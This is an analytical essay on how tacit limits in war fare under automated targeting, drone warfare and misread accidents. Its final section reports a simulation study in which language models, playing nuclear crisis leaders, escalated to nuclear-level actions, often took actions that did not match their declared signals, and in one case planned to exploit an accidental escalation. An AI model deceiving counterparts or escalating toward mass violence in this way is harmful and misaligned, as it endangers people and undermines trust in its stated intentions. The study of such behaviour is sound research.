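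A no-strike list needs somebody to keep it up to date. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American officials told the New York Times an investigation had found the United States responsible. RUSI says the cause appears to have been faulty historical data. According to an article on Katrina Manson's history of Maven carried by techyes, the school had once been part of an Iranian naval base but was listed online as a school. RUSI calls this a human error, which seems right about who is to blame. But a program applies an outdated record as reliably as a correct one, and at a thousand targets a day people have little time to notice that a record is old.

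Schelling thought enemies were most likely to settle on limits defined by borders or whole classes of weapon. Software handles both fairly well, so these limits are among the easiest to encode.

Limits that depend on circumstances are much harder to automate, because some people fight without looking like fighters. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that a machine can recognise a soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands, but concedes that a lookout or a man directing mortar fire by phone is hard to detect. Limits on the general level of violence are harder still, because most encoded rules apply to one strike at a time. If a rule allows at most one expected civilian death per strike, it permits up to 80 expected deaths a day at 80 strikes and up to 1,000 at 1,000 strikes. The enemy notices the total and may conclude that the old limit no longer holds, although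 nobody changed the rule.

### "Do not strike across the river"

Suppose two armies have come to treat a river as a limit, and neither attacks the far bank. One of them writes this limit into its targeting software. The program stores the far side as a polygon of map coordinates. For each proposed target, it draws a line outwards from the target and counts how many times the line crosses the polygon's edge. If the number is odd, the target is inside the polygon and the program rejects it.

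This works well for a fuel depot ten kilometres from the water. Near the river, the program has to allow for errors in position. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ = 50 metres. A target that appears to lie b metres short of the far bank is really across the river with a probability of about Φ(−b/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. To keep this below one in 1,000, the program has to reject everything within 3.1σ, or about 155 metres, of the far bank. If the river is 200 metres wide, this margin lies entirely over the water, but if it is 30 metres wide, the enemy gains a safe strip 125 metres deep on the near bank, where the limit allows attacks.

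Jamming makes a drone's position less certain. Ukraine's drones can navigate without satellite signals by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images. A flood that moves the riverbank could then mislead a drone about its position where the limit depends on knowing that position.

Targets also move. Suppose a drone needs 30 seconds to reach a truck that is driving at 15 metres a second towards a bridge on the boundary. The truck will travel 450 metres in that time and may already have crossed. The drone will follow it across unless its program keeps checking the boundary after locking on. A program that does this has to break off the attack if the truck crosses, so someone must decide beforehand where the drone should crash instead.

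Better sensors would fix most of those problems, but they wouldn't help where the line on the map differs from what the two armies understand by it. A power station on the near bank may supply the enemy's factories on the far bank. The program would allow an attack on it, but the enemy may well treat that attack as a breach. The enemy might also move guns to the far bank and start shelling. Human officers might work out an exception that the enemy tolerates, firing back only at guns that have fired and stopping when those guns stop. The program would keep rejecting those targets until someone wrote the exception, and a carelessly written one ("artillery on the far bank is permitted") would allow attacks on every battery there, including those that have never fired.

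A limit that governments deny is probably the kind least suited to targeting software. In the Korean War, both superpowers tolerated a secret air war between their pilots as long as neither acknowledged it. If a government programmed such an understanding into a targeting system, it would be recording an arrangement it claims does not exist, where many people might read it. CSIS estimates that Maven, a US military AI system used in targeting, has about 80,000 users.

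### What armies in Ukraine and the Middle East have automated

Drones in Ukraine began using targeting software to overcome jamming. The Kyiv Independent describes the basic version, in which a pilot clicks on a target while the video link still works and the drone keeps heading for it after the link fails. The pilot chooses the target, so whether a limit is observed still depends mainly on the pilot. In 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still required an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

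The technology has spread quickly since. Trench Art, a news site on the war, dates the large-scale use of AI guidance on short-range drones to 2025 and on mid-range drones to 2026. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that by October 2026 dozens of Ukrainian units were using the autonomous Lupynis-10-TFL-1 drone and Russia was also deploying AI drones.

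People who work with these weapons disagree about how good they are. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Brigade told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" that did badly with moving vehicles. A drone programmer in the National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, described the current technology as "task-level autonomy", meaning that software does particular jobs such as tracking and the final approach. The defence ministry says the software in its mid-range drones also recognises the target. But it doesn't say in how many strikes the software did so, and it has an interest in making the drones sound capable.

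Russian troops have begun painting vehicles in zebra stripes to confuse the software. The ministry says its systems can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat. This contest is bad for any limit based on target types, because an army that learns what the enemy's software is allowed to attack has a reason to disguise its trucks as something else.

The numbers are larger in Iran, though most are counts of targets, not decisions. Central Command reported more than 13,000 targets struck by 9 April 2026, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the American campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, estimated in *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) that the United States and Israel hit about twice as many targets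 in the first days of the campaign as Israel had at the start of its bombing of Gaza. Senior American officials said that Maven helped pick the top-priority targets and the weapons. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well it performed.

The sharpest dispute over human review concerns Gaza, where Israel used a program called Lavender to generate lists of suspected fighters. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) repeats reports that officers approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic, without examining how the program reached them. Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike was probably wrong. Relying on a Washington Post investigation, they attribute the results to the level of confidence Israeli commanders would accept.

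If the first account is correct, approval had become a formality, and more time for review would help. Under the second account, commanders loosened a limit by accepting a lower standard of proof, and the software then applied that standard to every name. More time for review would do little to correct this.

### Whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes

People who rely too much on a machine's advice may follow it when it is wrong, or may fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Psychologists call this automation bias.

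Kahn and colleagues tested the first form in May 2025 on 236 US Army cadets at West Point. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each pictured aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's. They usually then received advice, said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education in nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022.

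In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials, including trials in which the advice was right, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, based on the paper's statistical model. Cadets were also more willing to switch when the adviser, human or AI, had been well tested, which is what one would want from an officer.

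The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 44 or 45 percent of trials, and treats this as a sign of distrust. That figure looks inflated, because it counts everyone who did not switch, and the number of trials suggests that this includes cadets whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. The paper counts 516 trials, close to the total of about 520 one would expect if 236 cadets each played five easy rounds and received AI advice in about 44 percent of them.

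The low rate of over-reliance is encouraging, but errors were easier to catch in the experiment than they would be in a war, because advice that is wrong half the time keeps people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera which found that people miss more errors when automation is consistently accurate. An officer who has approved 500 good targets in a row is in a worse position to catch the next error than a cadet who saw one a minute ago. The experiment also could not test the second form of over-reliance, in which the machine gives no warning. If a school is missing from the no-strike list, the map shows no blue outline around it, and the officer has no bad advice to reject.

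Wrong answers from an AI can mislead even experts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw one. Having the software give explanations may not help. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether they were right or wrong. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

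The reviewer helps preserve a tacit limit mainly by noticing what the rules left out, such as the power station that supplies the far bank. None of these experiments measured whether reviewers notice such omissions. That takes knowledge of the enemy and time to think, and a reviewer whose job is to confirm that a yellow box contains a missile launcher may have neither.

### Whether machines would keep limits better than soldiers

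The case for automated targeting starts with how badly people perform under pressure. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, and the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. A program doesn't panic or want revenge for a friend, and it doesn't get tired in the twentieth hour of a battle, when a human gunner might stop caring which side of the river he is firing at.

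*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* also compares autonomous weapons with the weapons that armies would otherwise use. It imagines an urban command centre with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians whose mops or telephones it mistook for guns. The article argues that the law would then require the attacker to use the drone, because its errors are predictable and it does less harm.

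That is a good argument about the laws of war, which accept some civilian deaths if they are not excessive. It applies less well to tacit limits. A drone that crosses a border by mistake only three times a month still crosses it, and the enemy will not care how the drone compares with a bomb.

There is also little field evidence that AI targeting has made strikes more careful. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars records from Somalia, where American forces began using an early version of Maven's image recognition in December 2017. Airwars counted 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after. The minimum number of civilian deaths per strike therefore rose from about 0.4 to 0.5. Shabibi acknowledges other causes. President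 Trump had relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia shortly before, and the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI. The figures don't prove that Maven caused the deaths, but they also provide no evidence that it prevented any.

Software would probably be more consistent than soldiers, and this changes how a limit fails. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have a 1 percent chance of breaking a limit on any day. There will be about ten violations a day, scattered along the front. If 1,000 drones run the same program, and it has a 1 percent chance each day of a fault that makes them all break the limit, the average is still ten a day. But the violations will come 1,000 at a time, about once every 100 days on average, with none in between. An enemy used to ten stray shots a day may ignore them, but would find it much harder to believe that 1,000 simultaneous attacks were an accident.

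The same uniformity makes a fault easier to repair. Engineers can correct it in every connected drone within hours, while an army has to retrain soldiers out of a bad habit unit by unit. Testing can also catch some faults before any enemy sees them.

Logs of each target and approval help whoever is in charge. A government that wants a limit kept can use them to find the officer who broke it. The same logs would also expose an officer who kept finding reasons to reject lawful targets, so the quiet discretion that trench soldiers used would be hard to hide. An operator could still claim occasionally that the picture was unclear, but probably could not do so regularly without being noticed.

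Central control also works only while a weapon has a radio link. If two governments agree at noon to move the line back by ten kilometres, their connected systems can receive the new map within minutes, but a drone already flying through jamming keeps the map it took off with. At 120 kilometres an hour, a 200-kilometre flight takes an hour and 40 minutes, so drones launched just before noon could still be attacking targets inside the new line at half past one.

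## How accidents and unmanned encounters are read by the other side

When a drone burns a fuel depot that both armies had been sparing, the soldiers there can't tell from the wreckage whether the enemy chose the target or the drone was using an outdated map. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones flew into Poland during an attack on Ukraine, and NATO forces shot some of them down. Moscow said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, and Belarus blamed jamming. President Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake, but Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk replied that it was not.

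The two allies were arguing over largely the same evidence. Dizikes (2025) notes in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that Russia frequently flew drones into NATO territory that year. Repeated incursions look suspicious, but a country that launches hundreds of drones a night near a border will also have many accidents there.

### Ordered, broken or unforeseen

Suppose an unmanned boat opens fire on a patrol ship. The right response depends on whether the enemy government ordered the attack, the boat malfunctioned, or the boat followed its instructions in a situation nobody had thought of. In the last case, the boat's program might treat any vessel that turns towards it at speed as an attacker, when the patrol ship was only turning to pick up a man overboard.

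| What the victim concludes | What would prevent a repeat | What happens if the victim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The government ordered the attack | Making another attack costly | Reprisals hit a government that thinks it has done nothing |
| The machine malfunctioned | Repairing or grounding that type of machine | Engineers find no fault, and the next encounter goes the same way |
| The machine followed its instructions in a way nobody foresaw | Changing the instructions | A government that ordered the attack escapes by promising an update |

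Unforeseen behaviour is the most awkward of these for the boat's owner, who can't honestly call it a fault and may want to keep the instructions that caused it because they protect its boats elsewhere. The owner may not even know why the boat acted as it did. Sacks (2023) points out in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* that the neural networks in such weapons offer little insight into why they made a particular decision.

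A claim of malfunction is hard to believe because a guilty government would make it too. Suppose the victim thinks an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely, and expects an innocent government to claim an accident every time and a guilty one to do so nine times in ten. The claim should then raise the victim's estimate of the chance of an accident from 50 percent to 1/(1 + 0.9), or 53 percent. Now suppose the government also grounds every boat of the type involved for a week. If 60 percent of innocent governments would do this but only 10 percent of guilty ones, the estimate rises to 87 percent. But even an innocent government may refuse to ground boats that its military depends on in the middle of a war.

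A state could offer evidence that its unmanned craft acted by accident, but the software and the logs are military secrets. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists the rules an unmanned craft follows in an emergency among the things a rival can't readily verify. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, writes that leaders tend to see an adversary as more centralised and disciplined than it is, so they are likely to mistake a stray machine's actions for deliberate policy.

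Governments sometimes accept that an incursion was an accident. In March 2022 an Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu without killing anyone. Two days later India blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Pakistan protested and asked for a joint investigation but did not fire back. That August India dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure, so its first explanation had been incomplete at best. Pakistan had good reasons to believe the launch was accidental, since there was only one missile, it had no warhead, and the border was fairly calm. None of these reasons would apply if a faulty update sent 50 armed drones over the same border during a war.

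CNAS suggests a standard signal for an unmanned craft that is out of control, which would belong in the kind of incident agreement that navies already have. If sent before any harm was done, the signal would be more convincing than an apology, partly because it would also reveal to the enemy that the craft was easy to capture.

### A Soviet officer and an American warship

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He did not fully trust the new system, ground radar showed nothing, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The alarm was indeed false, because the system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket engines.

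Petrov asked whether a government would order such an attack, a check that a program that only grades sensor readings does not perform. Churchill could have asked the same about the twelve German bombers over London in 1940. But Petrov's argument was weaker than its fame suggests, because American planners had been working on limited nuclear strikes since the 1970s. He later said he had been only about half sure. His report wasn't the last safeguard either, since the decision to launch lay with people above him.

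The opposite happened in July 1988, when the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes overrode a combat system that was right and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported, while fighting Iranian gunboats, that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the US Navy's investigation found that the system had recorded it climbing.

The United States called the shootdown an accident, but Iran's leaders treated it as deliberate. The Forge, an Australian military journal, quotes Ayatollah Khomeini urging Iranians to go to the front and fight America. The US Navy punished nobody, and the captain later received a medal for his time in command, which did little to support the claim of an accident. Yet Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks after the shootdown. Some historians think its leaders believed the attack meant the United States was about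 to join the war on Iraq's side. If so, the misreading helped end the war, though nobody could have relied on it to do so.

### From a flash crash to a flash war

Petrov had a few minutes to think. The worry about autonomous weapons is that opposing sides' machines might react to each other before anyone has even that much time. Paul Scharre, a writer on military technology, made this argument for CNAS (2018) using an analogy from the stock market.

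On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a large investor began selling 75,000 contracts tied to an index of American shares. Its program sold in proportion to the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and resold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so the investor's program sold faster. At one point the high-speed programs traded 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Prices collapsed, and the Dow Jones index was briefly down about 9 percent on the day. The exchange's computer then halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and most shares had recovered within about 20 minutes.

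A flash war could start when two navies send unmanned craft into the same strait with instructions to answer threats. One craft mistakes a sharp turn for an attack and fires. Others detect the shot and fire too, and the next machines classify each reply as another attack. By the time the admirals understand what is happening, they have lost dozens of craft and perhaps a crewed ship. Scharre points out that battlefields have no circuit breaker like the one that halted trading in the 2010 flash crash. Nor can anyone undo a missile hit, as the exchanges did when they cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades afterwards.

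Human involvement doesn't necessarily help. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law notes that investors worsened the 2010 flash crash by selling, even though the market was tightly regulated. Machines may also fail to recognize attempts to de-escalate. Burgess Laird, in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), imagines one side easing its attacks to make room for talks. Weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity might treat the lull as a chance to advance.

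Weapons have to travel, which limits how fast two sides can exchange attacks. Drones that fly at 120 kilometres an hour between bases 60 kilometres apart take half an hour each way, so an attack, a reply and a second attack take 90 minutes. Weapons also run out. A trading program can buy a contract and immediately resell it thousands of times over, but an exploding drone can be used only once, and somebody has to decide whether to send more. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, expects most autonomous weapons to make decisions slowly enough for people to stay in control. The exceptions it gives are mainly defences against missiles, cyberattacks and electronic jamming. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* criticised strategists for making untested claims about flash wars, in which automated systems escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene.

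This reply works better for some weapons than others. A missile flying at a kilometre a second covers those 60 kilometres in one minute, and craft shadowing each other in a strait may be only a few hundred metres apart. The other side may also feel pressure to act quickly. CNAS's 2024 study argues that in modern naval warfare a smaller fleet can become the larger one within minutes by firing first. An admiral who has just lost several ships to a malfunction might not wait for an explanation.

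Machines already within range of each other could plausibly fight a battle in seconds. Turning that battle into a war would usually take longer and need orders from people, who would have little information and would face false alarms from faster sensors. The first few seconds therefore matter mainly for what those people conclude from them.

### A game between people and thinking machines

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues tried out some of these ideas in a wargame for the 2020 RAND report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The game set China against the United States and its allies in a future crisis in East Asia, with many autonomous systems on both sides. The Americans and Japanese mostly had people make the decisions and sent machines into danger. China left more decisions to AI but had more crews at sea.

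According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the game, the United States began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI adviser. It then held exercises with Japan, with the ships' missile defences on full automatic. China only watched. Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China moved on to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down unmanned ones. The allies then sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, causing the first deaths of the game. China responded with a mass missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew.

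RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The moves in its wargame give more support to its other finding, that people struggle to interpret machine decisions. The fully automatic defences did not trigger any escalation, but the blockade confused the people it was meant to impress. China may also have thought that destroying unmanned ships and aircraft was a mild step. The allies saw it as the final provocation and responded by killing a crew.

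This was a single game, with no parallel version in which people made all the decisions, so it can't show that autonomy caused the result. Wong and colleagues drew a sensible general lesson from it, that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines are exposed to danger, and most likely when those roles are reversed. But the cautious arrangement put the allies at a disadvantage, because China kept the initiative and chose when to escalate while they reacted.

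Players also switched their systems to autonomous mode to show resolve. Sacks describes how this might work in a naval blockade. A navy announces that its unmanned ships will attack anything that comes within a set distance and that no human will intervene, so an approaching captain knows he will be attacked if he comes too close. Sacks considers this stable if the ships are reliable and the captain believes the announcement. But the captain may suspect a bluff, as an adversary might with an automated nuclear threat.

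### The loss of a drone and the loss of a crew

The best evidence on how people respond to attacks on machines comes from wargames run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), he randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. He held the games at Harvard and an MIT laboratory in autumn 2017, according to his earlier account, *Game of Drones* (2019).

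Each team played American military planners and had 30 minutes to respond to a crisis between two invented countries. Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, an American ally, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12, a small plane, and that its crew of four had died.

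| Decision | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crew (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| Troops sent in to recover remains or wreckage | 1, only if easy | 2 |

An officer on one of the drone teams said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Another player joked about sending Katunia a bill. An officer on a team that had lost a crew said the gloves were off.

Lin-Greenberg considers the sample too small for statistics. But if the type of aircraft had made no difference, and three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three that had lost a crew is 1 in 35, so the difference is probably real. The drone was also cheaper (about $4 million, against $17 million for the plane), though the teams that had lost a crew never mentioned money.

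A survey of 158 American officers separated the effect of losing an aircraft from the effect of any deaths. The officers chose among five responses, ranging from doing nothing to an air strike on the missile site. They wanted a harsher response to the loss of a crewed plane than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot was rescued. These officers therefore saw the difference between crewed and unmanned aircraft as one of kind, which a tacit limit needs.

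However, all the players were on the American side, and no opposing team responded to their moves. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) asked whether Chinese or Russian officers would respond in the same way, but neither the games nor the survey can show whether they would.

The teams that lost a drone also thought Katunia should face consequences. Several players worried that ignoring the shootdown would invite another. One team threatened force if it happened again and planned to escort later drones with fighter jets, which would expose pilots to the danger that using a drone had avoided.

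Real incidents mostly fit the pattern that states respond less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But states don't always retaliate when a crew is killed. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, President Nixon sent a large fleet but ordered no strikes.

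### The Global Hawk in 2019

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone was in Iranian airspace, but the United States denied this. According to The Forge, President Trump ordered a strike on Iran and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. The United States attacked Iranian computer systems instead.

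Trump said he had expected the strike to kill about 150 people, which he thought out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. "We had nobody in the drone," he said. An Iranian commander said that an American plane with about 35 people aboard had been flying nearby and that Iran had chosen not to shoot at it. Trump publicly called that choice wise. Adversaries rarely describe the same limit so openly within days of an incident.

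Trump also said at first that he found it hard to believe the shootdown was intentional, and suggested that somebody "loose and stupid" had made a mistake. At the time, Iran was proudly calling the shootdown a message. An innocent explanation can help a leader who doesn't want to retaliate, even when the other side denies it.

The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) argues that the lack of a crew kept the shootdown from opening a wider war. The Forge sees the same incident as a warning, arguing that Iran took the risk because the aircraft had no crew, and misjudged how close the United States would come to bombing Iran in response. Both are probably right. The distinction between crewed and unmanned aircraft made the attack more likely and the response milder. But the limit survived because a president changed his mind in the last hour, so it isn't very secure.

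### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was the first in which two nuclear-armed states sent large numbers of drones against each other. It followed an April attack in Indian-administered Kashmir that killed 26 people, most of them tourists. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement.

Drones came after air and missile strikes, whereas one would expect them to have come first if they had formed a new, lower step. India opened on 7 May with air and missile strikes on nine sites, and Pakistan shot down some Indian jets. On 8 May Indian drones attacked Pakistani air defences, including a radar at Lahore, and Pakistan said it had brought down more than two dozen of the drones. India said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones against 36 places that night. On 10 May India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, and Pakistan struck back at Indian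 bases before a ceasefire that afternoon.

The drones let both governments keep fighting for two days without risking more pilots. That matters because in 2019 Pakistan captured an Indian pilot, and his fate became the centre of that crisis until Pakistan released him. In 2025 neither side treated its lost drones as a grievance to avenge. Both also seem to have kept their crewed aircraft on their own side of the frontier throughout.

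But the drones were also useful for preparing further attacks. Indian officials thought the Pakistani swarm was probably meant to test their air defences and gather intelligence, and India used its own drones to attack the radars that protected Pakistan from air strikes. Missile attacks on air bases followed within two days. On balance, the drones seem to have done more to make attacks easier than to give the two sides a point at which to stop, though four days of fighting with disputed facts can't settle the question. Without drones, the governments might have stopped on 7 May or moved straight to attacking the air bases.

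### When a machine can be lost without reprisal

Lin-Greenberg and CNAS both see some promise in an understanding that a side need not retaliate when it loses machines. CNAS tested its proposals in a tabletop exercise about a South China Sea crisis in which both superpowers deployed large unmanned forces (Breaking Defense, 2024). In its study, CNAS calls unmanned systems a possible "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, below an attack on people.

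However, because shooting down a drone is less escalatory, it is also an easier decision to make. In a survey for a later book by Lin-Greenberg, officers were five times more likely to shoot down an Iranian drone than an equally threatening crewed jet. Alnajar, reviewing the book, complains that it never assesses whether more frequent but less escalatory incidents mean more or less violence overall.

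Switching from crewed aircraft to drones can lead to more military strikes even if each loss is less likely to provoke them, because more aircraft may be lost. Suppose a country flies 100 crewed patrols a year, the enemy shoots down 1 percent of them, and 80 percent of shootdowns lead to strikes. That makes 0.8 rounds of strikes a year. With drones, the country might fly 300 patrols because no pilot is at risk, and lose 5 percent of them, or 15 drones a year. The switch would then reduce the number of strikes only if fewer than about one in 19 drone losses led to them.

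Four restrained teams in a wargame are too few to show that the risk is that low. If each team had had a 40 percent chance of choosing strikes, there would still have been a 13 percent chance that all four held back. Fifteen losses a year would also be harder to tolerate than one. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated attacks to bring harsher responses, especially from countries with few drones, and the allies in the RAND game ran out of patience after the loss of a ship and some aircraft.

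The understanding is most useful where both sides fly similar drones on similar missions, such as watching a disputed coast, and each can respond to a loss by shooting down one of the other's drones. The attacker also has to be sure that nobody is on board, which is easy with a small drone but harder with a ship that can sail with or without a crew.

The loss of an unmanned craft can be dangerous if the machine matters more than a crew would. A government that lost the satellites that warn it of nuclear attack might think a first strike was coming. The response may be milder for some other satellites. CIMSEC's *U.S.-China Tensions and How Unmanned Military Craft Raise the Risk of War* quotes a quip among space experts that satellites have no mothers, and suggests that Washington might not escalate at once if China destroyed a billion-dollar intelligence satellite.

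The two sides may also disagree about how to classify the machine. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* recounts how China seized an American underwater drone in 2016 and called it a hazard to navigation. The United States said the drone was a vessel with sovereign immunity, so seizing it was unlawful. China returned it within days, but the incident did not settle whether China would treat the next drone as a vessel or a hazard.

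Finally, tolerance for losing a machine doesn't extend to what the machine does. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria. Iran may have thought it was risking only a drone, but Israel regarded the flight itself as an attack and bombed the base the drone had flown from. Syrian missiles brought down one of the Israeli jets. The pilot survived, but Israel reportedly went on to destroy more than half of Syria's air defences.

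## Whether language models keep limits in simulated crises

After losing a drone or a crew, a government has to guess what the other side meant and what it will do next. Its staff may soon ask a language model. Researchers can test the model beforehand in a crisis simulation, where it plays a state's leader and chooses actions turn by turn. In the simulation that has attracted the most attention, nearly every game reached the level of nuclear use.

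### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other. Each pair played six games and each model played a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The models led two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

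On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then chose a signal, which declared what it intended to do, and an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's latest signal only after the turn was over, so a warning arrived together with the attack it announced.

The models chose from 30 actions adapted from Herman Kahn's escalation ladder. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. Payne gave the models only verbal descriptions of the actions but assigned each a number for scoring: 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike, 850 for a threat to destroy cities and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war.

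The program also produced accidents. Whenever a side chose an action at a nuclear level, even an announcement that it was considering nuclear weapons, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
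| Wins against other models, with deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached 450 or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached 850 or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |

At least one side reached 450 in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

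No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which made up about 7 percent of choices. Opponents backed down after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level acts, and less often after acts at 450 or above (the paper gives both 18 and 14 percent).

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, the median of its highest action in each game was 175, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward without firing them. With a deadline, the median rose to 900. In one such game, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional offensive. Gemini treated the threat as a bluff and predicted more conventional fighting. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, "strictly limited to military targets". An accident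 then turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

### Recognising a line and respecting it

According to Payne, all three models treated the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as different in kind. They still took that step in most games. Schelling thought everybody would recognise this line, and the task made it fairly easy for the models to do so, because the nuclear options had names like "Limited Nuclear Use".

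In a crisis, unlike in a coordination puzzle, a side may break a limit because everybody recognises it. Claude wrote in one game that limited nuclear use would serve "to demonstrate that conventional defeat will not be accepted passively". The demonstration works only if the other side also sees the limit as important. We can therefore know where a model thinks the limit is and still know little about whether the model will keep to it.

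The models mostly stopped short of strategic nuclear war. Claude threatened to destroy cities in about two thirds of its games but never went further. GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice, both times by accident. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, once, in a scenario where it was told that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would face annihilation. Payne concludes that the models put the firebreak, the line that limits escalation, much higher than human strategists have.

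The table's figures for nuclear use, 64 to 86 percent, are upper limits on how often each model used a nuclear weapon. They count every action scored at 450 or above, including the threats against cities at 850 and 950, in which no weapon goes off. Claude described one of these threats as "staying below actual nuclear use".

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the program prompted the models to consider doing so, and opponents treated accidents as deliberate. In one game, Gemini planned to exploit an accident because it had made Gemini look more willing to take risks than it was.

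Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain others' actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. That seems a little unfair to the models, because in the middle and upper parts of the ladder, Claude's actions exceeded its signals 60 to 70 percent of the time, while the chance of an accident was never more than 15 percent. An opponent who assumed that Claude had exceeded its signals on purpose would probably have been right more often than not. In the trenches, the Saxon soldier's apology for his artillery was believable partly because his unit had been keeping the truce. An apology from a player with Claude's record would have been much harder to believe.

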